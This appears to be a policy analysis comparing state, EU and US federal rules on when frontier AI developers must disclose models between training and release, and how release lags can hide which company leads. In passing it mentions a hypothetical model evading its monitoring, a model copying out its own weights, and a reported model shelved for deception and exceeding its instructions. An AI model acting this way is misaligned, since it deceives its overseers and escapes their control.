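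Only the Attorney General can sue, and the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. That is at most 0.2 per cent of annual revenue for a company just above the revenue threshold, and far less for the leading developers. If several months of secrecy were worth more to Alder than the fine, the fine alone would not make it report on time, although bad publicity and the prospect of repeated penalties might. The penalty clause covers only large developers, so SB 53 sets no fine for a smaller developer that breaks the law by publishing no report.

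*Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report of 10 November, examines how California should implement SB 53. In their view, acting early on weak evidence may entrench bad rules, waiting may leave the public exposed, and SB 53 offers a way out of this dilemma. The law is meant to produce the missing evidence by trusting companies to design and disclose their own safety practices while letting government bodies check their claims. Singer and colleagues treat several basic choices as still open, including which companies the rules should cover, how detailed frameworks should be, and how officials should sort incident reports.

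They also say that California still has to build up its capacity for evaluating models, make sure enough information about serious incidents reaches the government, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research. The September hack is a good argument for better incident reporting. Automated research bears most directly on the timing of disclosure, because a company could use a model to build its successor for months before releasing either. The quarterly summary is the only regular report in SB 53 that could reveal this, and only if the company judged that the work carried a catastrophic risk. A sharp rise in research speed is not one of the dangers the law lists.

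The "verify" half of the approach is also weakest before release. Under SB 53, the Office of Emergency Services receives a summary but has no power to inspect the model or demand the assessment behind it. The Carnegie authors know the law well and have some ties to the parties involved. One has since joined the Office of Emergency Services and another Anthropic.

### What New York and Illinois change

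In *Regulating the Frontier* (2026), John Bailey of the American Enterprise Institute, a think tank, compares the three state laws and defends their common approach. He argues that compulsory transparency is the right starting point for a technology that changes too fast for detailed rules to keep up. That is a reason to prefer reports to technical commands, but it doesn't settle when the reports should arrive, and the three states differ slightly on that.

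New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act was originally more independent of California's SB 53. Governor Kathy Hochul signed it on 19 December 2025 on the basis of changes that brought it closer to the California law (Gluck, 2026, *Comparison of California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act*). She signed the final text on 27 March 2026, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), a law firm's summary. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act to Align More Closely with California* describes the two states' transparency reports as identical. Illinois Governor JB Pritzker signed SB 315 on 6 July 2026. The law firm Wilson Sonsini (2026) reports that legislators modelled it largely on the California and New York laws.

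| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| In force | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027, with framework and audit duties a year later |
| Public report on a model | Before or at release | Same | Same |
| Internal-use summaries | Every three months, or a reasonable schedule the developer sets | Every three months, or a schedule the office agrees to | Every three months, or another schedule, apparently with the agency's agreement |
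| Critical safety incident | 15 days after discovery | 72 hours after a determination or reasonable belief | 72 hours after a reasonable belief |
| Imminent danger to life | 24 hours | Same | Same |
| Filing needed to develop a model | None | Company details, renewed every two years | Company details, renewed every year |
| Independent audit | None | None | Every year |

California's law gives developers 15 days to report an incident, counted from when they discover it. The New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act* gives them 72 hours, which can start as soon as they learn enough to reasonably believe that an incident has occurred. Suppose Alder's staff see strong signs on 1 October that Heron has been evading its monitoring, and confirm it on 11 October. New York's deadline would be 4 October, while California's could be as late as 26 October if "discovering"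 means confirming. Both laws define an incident the same way, so an event too small to trigger California's deadline is also too small to trigger New York's.

New York also does not let developers set their own schedule for internal-use summaries. Illinois is less clear, because its phrase "agreed upon by the Agency" could apply to the schedule or only to later updates, although the first reading makes more sense. New York lets its office send the summaries to other government bodies. California's list of what can be shared omits them, and Illinois allows such sharing only for incident reports. New York's law also appears to contain a drafting error. It exempts internal-use reports from public records law by referring to the section on frameworks and transparency reports, but the duty to file internal-use reports is in the next section. A court would probably read the exemption as intended.

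New York's early duties can start later for a model developed and used elsewhere. The RAISE Act applies only to models developed, deployed or operated at least partly in the state. If Alder trained Heron in California and only Californian staff used it, New York's office might receive nothing about it before the partner release. If engineers in a Manhattan office used Heron from month 8, New York's office could expect a summary.

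Both newer laws forbid a large developer to develop, deploy or operate a frontier model in the state without a current disclosure statement. This rule formally applies during development, but the statement covers only the company's names, addresses, main owners and contacts, and need not mention any model. The state then publishes a list of the companies that have filed. Alder would already be on it because of its older models, so Birch would learn nothing about Heron from the list. The list could reveal a new developer, however. If a large bank began training its first frontier model in New York, its name could appear there long before it had anything to sell.

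New York's office may also consider new reporting requirements without returning to the legislature. The Act's examples are information gathered after an incident, plans for sharing information, and copies of safety frameworks, so using this power to require notice of planned training would be a stretch. California's officials have less authority. An earlier version of SB 53 let the Attorney General make rules, but the Future of Privacy Forum notes that the final version instead has the Department of Technology recommend changes to the legislature.

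The Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* changes the meaning of release slightly by excluding access for "researching" a model as well as for developing or evaluating it. A university could study Heron's inner workings for a year without triggering the duty to disclose publicly. The exclusion would not cover a chemistry laboratory that used Heron to design molecules, because it applies to research on the model, not research done with it.

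Illinois requires transparency reports from January 2027, but they must summarise assessments made under a framework that the state doesn't require until January 2028. Most affected companies will already have a framework because of California's law, so the mismatch should matter little.

The larger change is that, from 2028, a large developer must hire an independent auditor each year to check whether it has followed the law's main requirements, including those on internal-use summaries. The auditor can see unredacted versions of published documents and other material it reasonably needs, under any security conditions the developer sets to protect its secrets. The auditor could then find that Alder had failed to send a summary about Heron, which neither Birch nor a watchdog group could detect. Within 30 days of receiving the auditor's report, the developer must publish a high-level summary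 of the findings and a redacted copy of the report. Because the audits are annual, the public might not learn of a missing summary until long after Heron's release.

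## Which rules ask for information between training and release?

The state laws require developers to disclose almost nothing about a model during training. The European Union's AI Act and an American executive order of June 2026 both let officials learn about a model earlier. Under the AI Act, a developer planning a large enough training run must notify the European Commission, the EU's executive body, within two weeks. The full safety report is due only when the model reaches the market. The American order invites developers to give the government access to a finished or nearly finished model for up to 30 days before outside partners receive it.

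### The two-week notice in Europe

The AI Act's strictest duties apply to "general-purpose AI models with systemic risk". The Act presumes that any model trained with more than 10^25 operations is one of these, and Alder's Heron exceeds that threshold by a factor of 25. The developer must notify the Commission "without delay and in any event within two weeks" after the model meets the threshold or "it becomes known that it will be met".

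The notice can fall due before training ends, or even before it starts, because the developer only has to know that the model will cross the threshold. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) explain that developers allocate chips in advance and so can estimate the total compute. The Commission expects developers to make this estimate before the main training run and to notify if it exceeds the threshold. A developer whose estimate falls below the threshold must keep tracking its usage, in case later training pushes the total over.

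Alder reserves its chips on 20 January and can calculate Heron's training compute that day, so on a strict reading its notice is due by 3 February. Alder might argue that it could not be sure until the run began on 20 May, which would make the notice due by 3 June. Either way, the Commission hears of Heron months before California's office, which receives its first summary on 30 September. On the strict reading, the Commission also hears ten weeks earlier than American officials would have under the quarterly rule proposed in 2024.

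The notice should give the estimated computation to two significant figures and explain how the developer calculated it. Alder would report "2.5 × 10^26" and show its calculation, but would not have to include training dates, test results or security measures. The guidelines also accept an error of up to 30 per cent, which limits what officials can infer about a race. If Birch reported 1.2 × 10^26, Heron would be the larger run even if both estimates were off by the full margin. If Birch reported 2 × 10^26, officials could not tell which run was larger.

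A developer can argue that its model should escape the classification because it does not match the most advanced models, but it then has to send much more information. The European Commission expects actual or forecast benchmark results and strongly advises including the model's design, size and training techniques. A company far behind the leader therefore has a reason to tell the Commission more than the leader does, since the leader can send one number. The developer's duties continue while officials consider its argument.

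The European count is also harder to avoid than California's. In an earlier example, Alder used Heron to produce training material for a smaller model of 5 × 10^25 operations, which is below the American threshold but above the European one. A European developer must also count the computation used to generate private training material, including discarded samples, but not the computation used to train Heron.

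### Work that never reaches the market

The AI Act's definition of a general-purpose model excludes models used for "research, development or prototyping activities before they are placed on the market". Taken alone, this would exempt every unfinished model, so no early notice could be required. But the European Commission's *General FAQ* describes the duty to notify as covering models "to be placed on the EU market", which suggests that the rules cover an unfinished model once its developer plans to sell it in Europe. A company training a model only for its own staff therefore has a good argument that it owes no notice.

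That argument has a limit. The guidelines treat a model as placed on the market if a company uses it for internal processes that are essential for providing a product or service to others, or that affect the rights of people in the Union. Suppose Alder's engineers use Heron from month 8 to run a service that European customers pay for. Heron may then be on the market six months before any partner can use it directly. If they use it only to research a successor, it probably isn't on the market yet. California's SB 53 has no equivalent rule.

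The word "essential" gives Alder room to argue that its engineers would have managed without Heron. The guidelines are also not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means.

### The safety report and the public list

The Act requires developers of these models to assess and reduce systemic risks throughout a model's life, which the Commission considers to begin with the main training run. The Act does not require regular reports on this work during training. Most of the reporting details are in the General-Purpose AI Code of Practice, a voluntary rulebook from July 2025 that companies can sign to show they are complying.

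Under the Code, a signatory must give the European Commission's AI Office a safety report by the time it places the model on the market. It can submit the report up to 15 business days later if it is acting in good faith and has supplied an interim version. The AI Office receives far more than the summaries that California requires, but the public sees only a summary, and only if publishing one would help assess or reduce the risks. Companies that don't sign must show the AI Office how they comply by other means, and the Commission warns that they may face more requests for information and access.

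The due date for Heron's report depends on where the model is supplied. Alder releases Heron to forty partners on 20 March. If any of them is a European firm that receives it commercially, even for free, the report is due then. If all forty are American, the date could move to the general release on 20 June, or later if Alder launches in Europe after other regions. An American partner could bring the date forward by building Heron into a product it sells in Europe, unless Alder has clearly ruled out such use.

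The Act also requires the Commission to publish an up-to-date list of models with systemic risk while protecting trade secrets, but it sets no deadline for adding a model. If the Commission listed Heron as soon as it received the notice, Birch could learn of the project in February, more than a year before California's public report. However, the duty to protect trade secrets gives officials a good reason to wait until Heron is on sale. Even if they listed it early, Birch would learn only that Alder had a model above a fairly low threshold, or one that officials had judged equally capable.

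Alder must also publish a summary of the content used to train Heron when it places the model on the market. California's transparency report doesn't give Birch this kind of information. The summary, however, comes too late to reveal how long Alder has had the model.

### What Europe could enforce from August 2026

The notification duty has applied since 2 August 2025, but for the first year the Commission could not fine anyone for ignoring it. That period ended on 2 August 2026 (European Commission, *Commission starts enforcing AI Act rules and new transparency requirements*, 2026). The maximum fine is now 3 per cent of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. A company with a turnover of €10 billion could be fined up to €300 million for one breach, compared with $1 million under SB 53. Models on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

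The AI Office can also demand documents, test a model and order a developer to reduce its risks. Wilson Sonsini's *EU AI Act Enforcement Phase Begins* (2026) reports that the office prefers to begin with "technical compliance dialogues" and to use its formal powers if these fail. In its guidelines, the Commission also encourages informal cooperation during training. If Alder chose to talk, an official could learn much more about Heron from a conversation than from the notice. It is less clear whether the office could demand access to an unreleased model. The Commission's broad view of a model's life supports such a demand, but the exclusion for work done before a model reaches the market gives Alder a reason to resist it.

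The EU also differs from California on theft of model weights. Under SB 53, Alder would not have to report a theft that injured nobody. The European Commission treats a serious security breach as reportable, including one in which a model copies out its own weights. The AI Office also now runs a secure channel for staff to report violations, which an Alder employee could use if the company skipped a notice.

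The EU AI Office may have too few staff to enforce the AI Act. Lawfare's *How Much Power Does the EU AI Office Actually Have?* cites a report by the think tank Pour Demain, which judged the office's projected staff and budget inadequate and recommended at least 160 staff for general-purpose models by 2030. According to the article, the Digital Omnibus, a proposal to postpone the Act's duties on high-risk AI systems, did not directly affect the office's enforcement powers.

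### From Mythos to Executive Order 14409

Anthropic's Mythos model changed the federal position in the United States. Anthropic gave it a restricted release in April 2026, and its reported ability to find thousands of software flaws across major operating systems alarmed the White House, according to CSIS. Kevin Hassett, director of the National Economic Council, said the administration was considering an order under which such models would be "released in the wild after they've been proven safe". Anthropic had already revealed the model's existence to its rivals by announcing it.

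The Next Web's *Trump signs downsized AI executive order* reports that the first draft of the order proposed a mandatory 90-day review and that Trump cancelled the signing planned for 21 May. He told reporters that America was leading China and that he didn't want to "get in the way of that lead", according to PBS's *Trump signs executive order*. On 2 June he signed a voluntary version with a 30-day window.

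The White House's *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) directs agencies to build a classified test of models' hacking abilities. The director of the National Security Agency decides which models score high enough to be "covered frontier models". A developer can ask whether a model still under development qualifies. The developer can then give officials access for up to 30 days before it plans to release the model to "other trusted partners", and work with the officials to choose those partners.

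JURIST's *Trump signs executive order calling for government access to frontier AI models*, a legal news report, misses those last words and describes the window as falling before release to the public. For Heron the difference is three months. Officials could start work on 18 February if the window is counted back from the partner release, but only on 21 May if it is counted back from the public release. By 21 May, forty companies had already been using Heron for two months. Even by 18 February, Alder's engineers would have been using it for five months.

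### The unpublished framework

Agencies finished the framework's details in early August, and the White House decided not to publish them. Most of what outsiders know comes from people briefed on a 4 August meeting. According to Axios' *Inside Trump's AI framework* (2026), the framework defines a covered model as a closed-source model (one whose developer keeps the weights to itself) with state-of-the-art capabilities and national security risks, but does not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national security risk". The threshold is classified, and officials share it with developers and researchers only "as appropriate", according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). The framework was still unpublished on 13 October, according to Conner's *The Many Open Questions* (2026).

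The AI Now Institute's *The New Secret White House AI Rulebook* lists Anthropic, OpenAI, Microsoft, Meta, Google and Nvidia among the companies taking part. A source told Nolan (2026, *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*) that only a handful of companies attended the meeting where officials discussed the arrangement, and that those companies agreed to it. Smaller developers worry that customers will prefer models the government has reviewed.

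Excluding open models, whose weights anyone can download, leaves out strong Chinese competitors. "This was never going to be the right tool for Kimi K3 or Qwen," an adviser said in Axios' *What Trump's AI framework means for China* (2026), referring to models from Moonshot and Alibaba. The AI Act covers these models if they exceed the threshold and their makers place them on the European market, even if the makers are based elsewhere. It exempts some open models from paperwork, but not those with systemic risk.

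At the August meeting, officials encouraged companies to submit versions as close to public release as possible. That makes sense for testing, because a late version behaves like the one customers will get. It also means officials would learn little about a model during training. The order lets a developer ask about a model under development, but the developer has to start that conversation.

The framework may also affect internal use. Submitted models would be kept in high-security environments with detailed access logs and limited employee access. Nolan takes this to suggest that a company's own staff would lose some access to their model during the review. If so, Alder could lose up to a month of Heron's help in building a successor, which would set it back in a race and give it a reason to submit late or not at all. But the reported wording could refer only to the copy held for the review,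 in which case Alder would lose little.

### The testing agreements

The government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), formerly the US AI Safety Institute, also tests models under agreements with individual companies, an arrangement that predates the order. Anthropic and OpenAI signed first, and Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI followed after Mythos. The first agreements gave NIST, the federal standards agency, access to major new models "prior to and following their public release". The Congressional Research Service, which advises Congress, points out that these agreements did not provide for public transparency about the tests and did not include every frontier company.

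These agreements base their timing on public release, while the June order uses release to partners. Alder could honour the quoted commitment in a CAISI agreement by handing Heron over either in May, after its partners had it, or in September, when it began using Heron internally.

### Too weak or too strong?

The Congressional Research Service argues that a voluntary scheme leaves gaps if a major developer declines to take part, that the criteria for covered models may be too narrow, and that the review may be too short to find the risks. The order's emphasis on hacking supports the worry about narrowness. A model that was unusually helpful with biological weapons but ordinary at hacking might not qualify, although the later phrase "national security risks" could cover it. The 30-day review is about as long as Alder spends testing Heron before putting it to work, and Alder's staff know the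 model far better than visiting officials would. The service also warns that storing sensitive model details in federal systems could attract attackers.

The administration's case rests on speed and cooperation. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) contrasts "working hand-in-hand with American industry" with Biden's "top-down regulatory approach", and argues that government should not stifle a private sector that leads the world in AI. The order rules out any mandatory licence. The case for cooperation has some merit, because companies that cooperate willingly can show officials a working model, whereas the 2023 order required only written answers. But a company that expects bad news has the most reason to decline, and the scheme does not address this.

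Other critics think the scheme is voluntary in name only. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to block foreigners' access to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The Center for American Progress' *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* reports that this ended public access to both models. On 26 June OpenAI launched GPT-5.6 only to a small group of partners, saying the government had requested this. On 8 July Axios reported that the administration had approved a broad launch. The Center is a liberal think tank hostile to the administration, but Adam Thierer of the free-market think tank R Street also calls the arrangement "de facto licensing".

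The sequence of events supports them up to a point. OpenAI changed its launch plan at officials' request two weeks after they restricted a competitor, and the two events were very likely connected. That is still an inference about OpenAI's motives, and it concerns control over release rather than access to information. A government can have great influence over when Alder sells Heron and still know nothing about Heron until Alder decides to ask permission.

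### The rules compared

The table applies each rule to Heron as if all the state laws were in force. Heron's training starts on 20 May, partners get access on 20 March the following year, and general release follows on 20 June. "Never" means that Birch learns nothing through the rule, although it might still learn of Heron from a leak or an announcement by Alder.

| Rule | Trigger | Content | Recipient | Earliest date Birch learns anything |
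|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 executive order (revoked 2025) | Training above 10^26 operations, planned or under way | Training activities, protection of weights, red-team results | Commerce Department, in confidence | Never |
| Proposed quarterly rule, 2024 (not finalised) | The same, with plans counted up to six months ahead | The same subjects, through detailed questions | Bureau of Industry and Security, in confidence | Never |
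| California, New York and Illinois: transparency report | Release to a third party | Product facts and risk summaries | Public | 20 March |
| California, New York and Illinois: internal-use summaries | A risk assessment of internal use | Summary of the assessment | State office, in confidence | Never, unless an Illinois audit summary mentions it from 2028 |
| EU notice | Knowing that training will exceed 10^25 operations | Estimated computation and method | European Commission | No fixed date; whenever the public list names Heron |
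| EU Code of Practice: safety report | Placement on the EU market | Risk assessment and safeguards | AI Office | No fixed date; only if Alder publishes a summary |
| EU training-content summary | Placement on the EU market | Summary of the training content | Public | 20 March with a European partner, otherwise 20 June or later |
| Executive Order 14409 | Developer's choice, up to 30 days before partner release | Access to the model | Federal officials, in confidence | Never |
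| CAISI agreements | Agreement with the company, before and after public release | Access to the model | CAISI | Never |

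## How long is the lag, and can it hide who is ahead?

Companies announce their releases but rarely publish when their own staff began using a model, so outsiders can measure the disclosure lag in only a few cases. In those cases, outsiders waited between six weeks and six months, and one model never reached them. If one company waits much longer than another, the public can easily think the leader is behind.

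### The documented cases

| Model | Earliest known internal date | First outside access | Lag |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | About September 2022 | March 2023 | About six months |
| Claude Mythos Preview (Anthropic) | 24 February 2026 | 7 April 2026, for selected partners | Six weeks |
| GPT-6.1 Astra (OpenAI) | 28 September 2026 at the latest | None | No end date |

The lag is best documented for Mythos. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026), released with the model on 7 April, reports that staff received a first early version six weeks earlier, on 24 February, after it had passed an alignment review (a check on whether the model behaves as its developer intends). The true lag could be longer, because Anthropic must have had a working model before that date to review it. It could also be shorter, because the early version may have been weaker than the one partners received.

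Ordinary customers waited longer. In a later system card, Anthropic (2026) described Claude Mythos 5 and Claude Fable 5 as two configurations of a new model. It offered Fable 5, which had added safeguards, to the general public and kept Mythos 5 for selected partners. The public could use Fable 5 until 12 June, when the Commerce Department's export controls ended access. If Fable 5 was at least as capable as Mythos Preview outside the areas its safeguards restrict, the public got that level of ability there at most three and a half months after Anthropic's staff did.

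GPT-4's six-month lag is a weaker guide to the present, because OpenAI now releases models much faster. *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra* (Gangwar, 2026) recounts that the company launched GPT-6 Astra early in September 2026 and Sol and Luna later that month. It had planned to release GPT-6.1 Astra in October. At that pace, a model held back for six months would be several versions out of date when released.

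OpenAI cancelled that October release. Ray (2026), in *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*, reports that the company confirmed the decision on 28 September, hours after a newspaper story about it. OpenAI's head of safety systems said the model had shown high levels of deception and a willingness to go beyond what it was asked to do. According to Gangwar, outsiders had expected the model to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially in working without human help. Since OpenAI did not release the model, California's SB 53 required no public report on it. The lag for its abilities lasts until OpenAI releases a comparable model.

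These cases come from only two companies and are not a fair sample. Anthropic chose to publish the February date, in a sentence that also mentioned a successful review. A company that had used a model for a year without reviewing it would have little reason to publish the date, so the typical lag could be longer than the documented ones.

### What METR saw inside Anthropic

Release dates show how long a company waited to release one model, but not how far its best internal model is ahead of its best public one on a given day. Only someone with access to internal data can measure that gap. METR, a non-profit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, got such access at Anthropic and published its findings on 5 November 2026. *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) quotes METR's list of what Anthropic provided, which included benchmark scores for internal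 models, the computing power used in each part of training, forecasts for a future model and interviews with staff.

In exchange, Anthropic could redact anything that was not already public. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could still state its broad conclusions, disclose that Anthropic had redacted material, and say whether its findings depended on that material. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it "could accelerate other AI developers". METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so the unredacted report would not have settled everything.

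METR concluded that Anthropic's capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as they had between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of 1.3 to 3 times. Mowshowitz argues that the internal models rule out a single jump at Mythos with an otherwise unchanged pace, which the public models alone would allow. By his account, adding the internal models raises the estimated speed-up from about 1.7 to about 1.9 times.

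The published data don't settle how large the change was. In *dprkay's Shortform*, a set of comments on the forum LessWrong, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart of a combined benchmark index in several ways. A jump at Mythos followed by progress 1.63 times as fast as before also fitted the points quite well. Progress still accelerates in that reading, so the two readings differ mainly in how much of the recent gain they treat as a one-off.

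Outsiders can misjudge a company's speed because its lag has changed. Suppose Alder, one of the two invented companies in the earlier examples, releases models one month after finishing them, and over a year this lag grows to four months. The public then sees twelve months of internal progress spread over fifteen months, so Alder appears to be moving at 80 per cent of its true speed. If the lag shrank, Alder would seem to speed up even if the pace of its research had not changed.

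The same chart gives a rough measure of the gap on a single day. dprkay noticed that two unnamed internal models had the same dates as public ones and scored 1.6 to 1.7 points higher. The index was rising by 29 points a year, so this was about three weeks of progress. dprkay infers from the matching dates that each pair came from the same underlying model. If so, the three-week gap is between two versions of one model, and Anthropic's next model could have been much further ahead.

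### Converting months into capability

A three-month lag matters more when AI is improving quickly. METR measures progress by "time horizon", which is how long skilled humans need for the tasks that a model completes half the time. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) found that time horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months (*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, METR's update of 20 November). The best public models had time horizons of up to 27 hours on METR's newer tasks, which are mostly in software.

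If a company's internal models follow the same trend, a lag of *L* months puts them ahead of its public models by a factor of 2^(*L*/3.6). The table shows the results for the lags above, assuming a public model at 27 hours.

| Lag | Internal horizon as a multiple of the public one | Internal horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Three weeks | 1.1 | 31 hours |
| Six weeks | 1.3 | 35 hours |
| Three months | 1.8 | 48 hours |
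| Six months | 3.2 | 86 hours |

A company with a six-month lag might be giving its internal models two-week projects while the models its customers use could manage only three or four days of work.

The conversion depends on the doubling time, which seems to be the more reliable part of METR's work. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR’s time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in how long the tasks take people, and the doubling time changed by less than 10 per cent in every variation. With that margin, a six-month lag would correspond to a multiple of between 2.9 and 3.6 in time horizon. The horizons were much less certain, since a systematic error in the human times could shift them by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. That error would shift all the models together, so it would change the hours in the table but not the multiples. ErnestScribbler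 could not test whether METR had used stronger people on the harder tasks, which could change the doubling time.

Multiplying a time horizon by the same factor does not always mean the same increase in difficulty, however. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI models on 228 tasks without METR's assumption that difficulty rises steadily with the logarithm of human time. Between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks were hardly more difficult for the models. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. Outside that range, difficulty rose roughly as METR assumes. Today's leading models have horizons far above 30 minutes, so the correction matters more for judging old lags than current ones.

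A larger doubt is whether horizons on tidy test tasks describe real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (2026), the writer Ramez Naam compared estimates based on METR's chart with data that OpenAI and Google had published about their internal research. For tasks that models complete 80 per cent of the time, the estimates were 33 times as long as OpenAI's figure and 41 times as long as Google's. OpenAI's figure also grew much more slowly between June and October than the chart would predict. If horizons in real research doubled only every seven months, for example, a six-month lag would mean a 1.8-fold difference in horizon instead of a 3.2-fold one. Naam's comparison uses horizons estimated from other benchmark scores, which may explain part of the mismatch. It is still a good reason to treat the table as an estimate of test performance and not of useful output.

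There is also an error in the other direction, because companies can run their models with far more computing than customers can afford. The forecaster Peter Wildeford, whom Mowshowitz quotes, loosely guesses that the difference is around 10,000 times. Staff may therefore get more out of a model than customers do, even when both have the same version on the same day.

A smooth trend also describes individual models poorly. According to the table, the six-week lag for Mythos should have hidden a factor of 1.3. *Over eight months of progress in two*, an outside analysis, argues in effect that Mythos brought more than eight months of ordinary progress in two. In early March, a rival who judged Anthropic by its best public model could have underestimated the company by most of that jump. The analysis cautions that Anthropic may tune its models more for the benchmarks it uses internally, and that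 the jump may have come from an unusually large training run that later models will not repeat.

### How the lag can reverse the order

Suppose Alder and its rival Birch are working towards a model with a 24-hour horizon. Alder finishes its model on 1 January and Birch on 1 March, so Alder is two months ahead. Alder tests its model, uses it internally and releases it on 1 July, six months after finishing it. Birch releases its model on 1 April, after one month. To the public, Birch appears to reach that level three months before Alder.

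The general rule follows from subtracting one release date from the other. If Alder's lag is *L*<sub>A</sub> and Birch's is *L*<sub>B</sub>, then

visible lead = true lead − (*L*<sub>A</sub> − *L*<sub>B</sub>).

Here that is 2 − (6 − 1) = −3 months, so Alder appears to be three months behind. The apparent order reverses whenever Alder's extra waiting time exceeds its true lead.

The error is as large when measured in capability as in months. If both companies' horizons double every 3.6 months and their lags stay the same, their models on 1 April would be as follows.

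| | Best internal model | Best released model |
|---|---|---|
| Alder | 43 hours | 13 hours |
| Birch | 29 hours | 24 hours |

To the public, Birch's models appear to handle tasks nearly twice as long as Alder's, but Alder's best model can handle tasks about one and a half times as long as Birch's.

If two companies both waited six months to release their models, the public would see their correct order and the correct gap between them, but six months late. Fudenberg and Koh assume a uniform lag in the extended version of their race model, where every internal model becomes public after the same fixed time, so neither firm can seem to lead by releasing sooner. But real companies set their own lags under a release-time rule.

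If outsiders know only that lags run from about one month to six, they can infer that two companies' lags differ by at most five months. A visible lead of more than five months is therefore a true lead, though its size is uncertain. A smaller visible lead doesn't show who is ahead. Birch's visible lead of three months, for example, could mean that it is anywhere from two months behind Alder to eight months ahead.

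Leading companies' releases are often closer together than that. OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra in early September 2026, and Anthropic's system card for Claude Opus 5.5 appeared towards the end of the month, judging from Mowshowitz's remark in November that it was six weeks old. A gap of a few weeks is much smaller than the differences between documented lags, so the release dates alone could not show which company was ahead. On 28 September, OpenAI had GPT-6.1 Astra in-house. A fair comparison of the two companies that day would have been between GPT-6.1 Astra and Anthropic's best internal model, and no outsider could have made it.

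Independent testing adds its own delay. The chart in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* is the usual reference for comparing models, but METR publishes a model's time horizon only once the model is public. Testing typically takes at least one to two weeks. METR added an early version of Mythos Preview on 8 May, a month after the partner release and more than ten weeks after Anthropic's staff began using it. METR also warned that its tasks at the time could not reliably measure time horizons above 16 hours, which makes it hard to rank two leaders that are both past that point. It had no figures yet for some notable models, including GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7. METR has since built harder tasks, and the gap between release and measurement may shrink, but a chart limited to public models still can't show unreleased ones.

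### What quarterly filing adds

Large developers can send internal-use summaries to California's state office before they release a model, but they do so quarterly, so the summaries also lag. If Alder finishes an assessment just after sending a summary, the office waits nearly three months for the next one. If assessments are spread evenly through the year, the average wait is about six weeks.

That is as long as the whole lag for Mythos Preview. Suppose a company files its risk summary on the last day of each quarter and assesses a model on the day its staff start using it. For a model that entered internal use on 24 February, the summary would be due on 31 March, a week before the release on 7 April. If internal use had started on 1 April with the same six-week lag, the company would have released the model on 13 May and filed the summary on 30 June, seven weeks after partners got access.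 Over a year, slightly fewer than half of the models with a six-week lag would appear in a summary before their release.

The filing works better for slow releases. If a developer holds a model for more than three months before release, a filing date will always fall within that period, and if it holds the model for six months, two usually will. These long delays are also the most likely to make the leading developer appear to be behind. The office would still have trouble working out who was ahead, since the summaries need not include dates or test scores.

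### Signals before release

Before a release, rivals can use sources other than official reports, such as leaks, published results, financial documents and voluntary company announcements.

Leaks can be specific. OpenAI's competitors learned from the story about GPT-6.1 Astra that the company had a new model, roughly when it had planned to release it, and why it would not. This was evidence of both progress and a delay. *Over eight months of progress in two* cites leaked information that Mythos Preview belonged to a new tier of models called Capybara, larger than Anthropic's Opus models. A leak like this shows rivals where a model fits in the company's range but not its test results.

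Outsiders can also estimate the size of a training run from a developer's overall supply of computing power. The same analysis does this for Anthropic's Mythos and arrives at around 10^27 operations, ten times the SB 53 threshold, though it labels the figure speculation. Funding documents can help with these estimates, because a company that sells shares to the public has to describe its business and spending in a prospectus that rivals can read. If Alder reported a commitment to buy 300,000 new chips for delivery in June, Birch could guess that a large training run would follow in the summer, but it would not know how well the run had gone.

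Published results are better evidence than announcements because other people can check them. In 2026 OpenAI published mathematical proofs that came from models it had not released. A correct proof shows that a model could do that piece of work by the date of publication, but not how many attempts failed, what the successful one cost, or whether the same model is good at writing software. Companies will also naturally choose to publish their successes.

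Companies have good reasons to reveal some of their internal progress. News of a strong internal model can attract investors and researchers, and may persuade customers to wait for the model instead of signing with a competitor. Publishing a result without releasing the model brings much of this benefit and gives rivals no model to copy or test. The reasons for secrecy are about as strong. A company may not want competitors to speed up, and details of its methods would help them directly.

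Anthropic followed this division when it redacted METR's report. It let METR publish the conclusion that the company's progress had roughly doubled in speed, but withheld evidence that could have helped other developers, so competitors learned very little about how Anthropic had sped up. OpenAI and Google, by contrast, published the figures on internal research that Naam used. Those figures put both companies' models well below the popular forecasts, so companies don't publish only what makes them look far ahead. OpenAI's and Google's figures come from different tasks, though, so they can't show which company leads.

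Anthropic's published safety policy also leaves the decision partly to the company. It commits Anthropic to covering every publicly deployed model in its risk reports, but an internal model only when Anthropic determines that it could pose significant risks beyond those of its public models. Anthropic updated this policy on 24 February 2026, the day its staff received Mythos. Anthropic's judgement of how dangerous Mythos was determined whether a report had to mention it that spring.

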